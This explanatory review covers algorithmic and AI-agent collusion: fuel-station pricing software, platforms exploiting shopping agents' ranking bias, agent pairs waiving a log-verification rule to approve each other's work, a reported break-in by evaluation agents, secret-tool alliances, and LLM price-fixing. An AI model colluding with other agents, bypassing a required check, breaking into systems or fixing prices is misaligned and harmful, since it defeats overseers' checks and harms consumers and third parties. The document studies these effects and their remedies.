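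Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. They reasoned that a brand's head office can make adoption cheaper for its stations, for reasons unrelated to local conditions.

| Local market | Change in the margin over the wholesale price |
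|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

Where both stations adopted the software, the average price rose by 4 cents per litre, which adds 2 euros to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. The highest prices fell slightly at stations without a local rival, which should also have gained if the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better.

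Two further findings suggest that the stations' software had learned not to compete. Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Each station also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Assad put the increase at 28 percent in an earlier draft, while a summary by two team members, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, gives almost 40 percent in markets where every station adopted. By then the team was using four measures to identify adopters, and only about 20 percent of stations qualified. The published version of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), reports the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins again rose only if all of them adopted.

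The pricing behaviour used to infer adoption could also have other causes. If a brand changed its whole pricing strategy in 2017, its stations might show the same breaks and earn higher margins without any new software, and using brand-wide adoption as a predictor would not correct for this. Clark and Ershov add that nobody knows whether neighbouring stations used the same program. If they did, the supplier could have used data from all its customers to coordinate their prices.

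Drivers pay the extra 4 cents whether or not stations punish rivals for cutting prices. The evidence for such punishment is weaker than the evidence for higher margins, because a station may follow a rival's price cut out of ordinary profit-seeking, and no one can run a forced-deviation test on past prices.

### Platforms, sellers and shopping agents

Buyers might defend themselves by using their own agents to compare offers. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market where this defense fails. Six sellers offer products of different quality, a platform ranks the products, and a shopping agent chooses one for the consumer.

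The platform and the sellers are Q-learners. The platform decides how much sellers' payments count in the ranking, which products get a badge, and whether to display a decoy that makes another product look better. Sellers decide how much to pay for prominence and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to the shopping agent. The shopping agent is a formula that Affonso calibrated to published measurements of language models' biases, especially their tendency to choose products near the top of a list.

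| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (honest ranking and descriptions) | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Consumers were harmed when the platform sold the top positions. Sellers alone did not harm them, because the best products had the highest profit per sale, so their sellers could afford the most promotion.

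Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion, but no threat of retaliation sustains it. The platform and the sellers each exploit the agent's biases for their own profit, and neither would gain by stopping. The sellers earn less than they would in the honest market, so they are hardly cooperating with one another. This shows that outsiders can lose a lot without any enforcement among those who profit.

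The 37 percent also depends on a very favourable baseline. Affonso's agent gives so little weight to quality and price that, without its biases, it would choose the best product only about 6 percent more often than the worst. By the same formula, consumers would then have a surplus of about 0.14, less than they get with the exploited agent. Consumers do well in the honest market because the platform puts the best product first and the agent relies on the ranking. The simulation mostly measures what consumers lose when that ranking is no longer reliable.

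An experiment with a real language model supports the concern about rankings. In *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol at a low setting shopped in a simulated store and bought the best product in every trial when there was no manipulation. When the platform placed preferred products in slots near the top of the results, the share of trials in which it bought the best product fell to 63.3 percent, even though the slots were labelled "sponsored". In one comparison, the agent bought inferior products in none of 60 trials, but in 48 of 60 once those products occupied a sponsored slot.

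### Agents that approve each other's work

Agents can also cooperate against third parties or the people they work for. During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another jointly broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR (August 2026).

Shi, Zhang and Yang studied a much milder case in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, a preprint from September 2026. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, pairs of agents worked through ten rounds of tasks such as testing code or querying a database. After each round, they discussed their work and then accepted or rejected each other's results.

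The instructions allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only if it had seen the complete log of that work. But the agents could exchange at most 1,000 characters per round, and the logs averaged 5,289, so an agent had to reject the work to follow the rule. The reward favored accepting, because the pair earned points for every verdict that matched the actual quality of the work, and most of the work was correct.

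Across ten models, both agents accepted in at least one round in 94 percent of runs, and doing so became a settled habit in 79 percent of runs. Both accepted in 66 percent of all rounds. Gemini-3.7-Flash agents usually agreed openly to break the rule. With GPT-5.6-Luna, one agent more often took the risk first and the other followed after seeing the reward. Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly reached the same conclusion without discussing it.

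*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the incentive to accept work without evidence. A correct verdict earns 10 points, and 87 percent of the work in its version of the game was correct, so accepting without evidence earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. The temptation grows as workers improve, because an agent that follows the rule and rejects work without evidence learns more often that its rejection was wrong.

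Each verdict adds to the reward separately, so an agent gains by accepting even if its partner keeps rejecting. Unlike members of a cartel, the agents therefore have no temptation to cheat on the arrangement and no reason to punish each other. The person who set the rule loses the independent check it was meant to provide, and about one in eight accepted pieces of work would be faulty. But a pair that obeyed the rule would also reject all the good work, so the experiment is better evidence of how agents handle conflicting instructions than of any wish to work against people.

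### When the reward stops or the partner changes

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested what keeps this behaviour going. He let pairs play with a reward until there had been two rounds in which both agents accepted unverified work. He saved 15 of these histories for each of three models, then resumed them with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the rounds that followed.

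| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty for accepting, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty for accepting, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
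| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never accepted each other's unverified work. The reward was necessary to start this behaviour, but mostly not to maintain it.

Most pairs kept accepting without a complete log, even though a penalty took away 10 points each time. Under the penalty, accepting could earn at most zero and rejecting could never earn less than zero, so agents responding to incentives should have stopped. Only GPT-6-Luna changed its behaviour sharply, and only when a message explained what it had done wrong. Sanctions may thus fail to protect outsiders even when agents receive them every time, because the agents don't connect the loss to the offence.

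The replacement results count a round only if both agents accept, so they don't show how each agent behaved. Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory. After the reward stopped, these new agents never accepted unverified work, but their partners still accepted it in 73 percent of verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent with DeepSeek and 56 percent with Gemini. With their old partners, the GPT-6-Luna agents had accepted it in 88 percent of verdicts and the Gemini agents in all of them. A partner that followed the rule therefore had some influence on two of the three models, although it could not punish them.

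When the reward continued, the newcomers learned to accept too. With Gemini, both agents accepted at least twice within five rounds in 13 of 15 runs with one newcomer, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. This also happened in 69 of 90 runs that brought in a different model. Collusion between Q-learners depended on the particular partner, whereas the language models had learned that a summary was good enough, which applies to any partner.

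Making it possible to obey the rule worked best. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faulty work for them to check. Agents from pairs that had twice approved each other's unverified work accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They had been waiving a rule they could not follow, and resumed checking as soon as they could follow it. The results cover only one type of task, though, and only pairs that had started to break the rule within ten rounds.

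Training can also make agents stick to such a rule when the reward favours breaking it. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with a separate training signal that depended on evidence:

- Without the complete log, accepting scored −1 and rejecting scored 0.
- With the log, a correct verdict scored +1 and a wrong one −1.

After training, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted work without evidence fell from 65 percent to 1 percent, and how well they did their own tasks did not detectably change. The trained agents still accepted work when the log arrived. They also followed the rule when paired with an untrained partner, but the partner kept breaking it.

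### Do models side with other models?

Agents might also harm outsiders because they prefer dealing with other AIs. In *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), language models chose between two products, or two scientific papers, from short descriptions, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The table shows how often the models chose the item described by GPT-4.

| Who chose | Products | Papers |
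|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95% | 82% |
| Llama-3-70B | 89% | 82% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 53% | 52% |
| People | 28% | 60% |

The human comparison came from a small group of research assistants, who could also say they had no preference. For papers, people also leaned towards GPT-4's abstracts, so those abstracts may have been better written. That explanation doesn't fit the products, where most people preferred the human text. The published version, *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), also reports that models favoured model-written text more often than people did.

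A preference for a certain writing style could explain these results, even if the models had no bias towards AIs as such. Mixtral and Llama, made by other companies, favoured GPT-4's product descriptions at least as strongly as GPT-4 itself did, so the models were not just favouring their own text. Yu (2025) points out in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that nobody told the models who had written each text. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) stress in *Reply to Yu et al* that much of the human text came from experts, such as professional copywriters and scientists. This makes poor human writing a less likely explanation, but doesn't show that the models favoured text because an AI wrote it. Sellers who write their own advertisements would lose business whatever the cause of the preference.

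Language models can also reproduce human favouritism towards one's own group. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained, and some that had been trained further, wrote more favourably about their own group and more negatively about others. But completing a sentence doesn't affect anyone's payoff, so this is weak evidence about what an agent would do in a game.

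In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested agents in four-player games. They offered one player a secret advantage, either a private message channel or strategic hints, to share with a partner of its choice. In one game, Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down, claim what they are and risk a challenge from the next player. The hints for this game told partners never to challenge each other.

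The models were told explicitly that the advantage was unfair to the other players, but ten of twelve accepted both kinds of offer at least 98 percent of the time. In games among four small open models, the partners then coordinated against the others and scored higher. Part of this was obedience, since the hints included instructions for coordinating.

The victims in these games were other AI players, so the results show favouritism towards a partner, not towards AIs in general. None of these studies made agents choose between people and AIs after telling them which were which. That would be the most direct test of whether agents side with one another against people.

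### Agents that refuse

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer that Zeng and Rudzicz described as unfair. When the researchers described the same advantages neutrally, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49 percent of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58 percent of the time and the hints 90 percent of the time. Claude also refused tools that were openly available to every player, so its refusals may have had little to do with fairness. Qwen accepted those tools, which suggests that it responded to the warning about unfairness.

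Claude's refusals still protected the other players. GPT-4.1 always accepted the hints, but it chose Claude as its partner 97 percent of the time. Because Claude declined, only 3 percent of these alliances formed. Without an explicit instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14 percent of the time.

Shi, Zhang and Yang's experiment contains a more surprising case of restraint. According to Rzeczpospolita, when the experimenters gave agents points for accepting work whether or not it was correct, rule-breaking by Gemini-3.7-Flash pairs fell from 72 percent of rounds to zero. These agents apparently broke the rule only when they could justify it as a more accurate judgement of the work.

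Models also differ in how readily they fix prices. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, another model read the records of simulated auctions and rated how illegal the conduct was. The share of games rated at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 75 percent for Grok 4 to 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta, with Claude Opus 4 at 36 percent. A low share might reflect respect for buyers or the law, or it might mean that the model was bad at organising a cartel. Recognising that price-fixing may be illegal doesn't always stop a model from attempting it. In Vending-Bench Arena, Claude Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible Sherman Act violation and later proposed price floors anyway.
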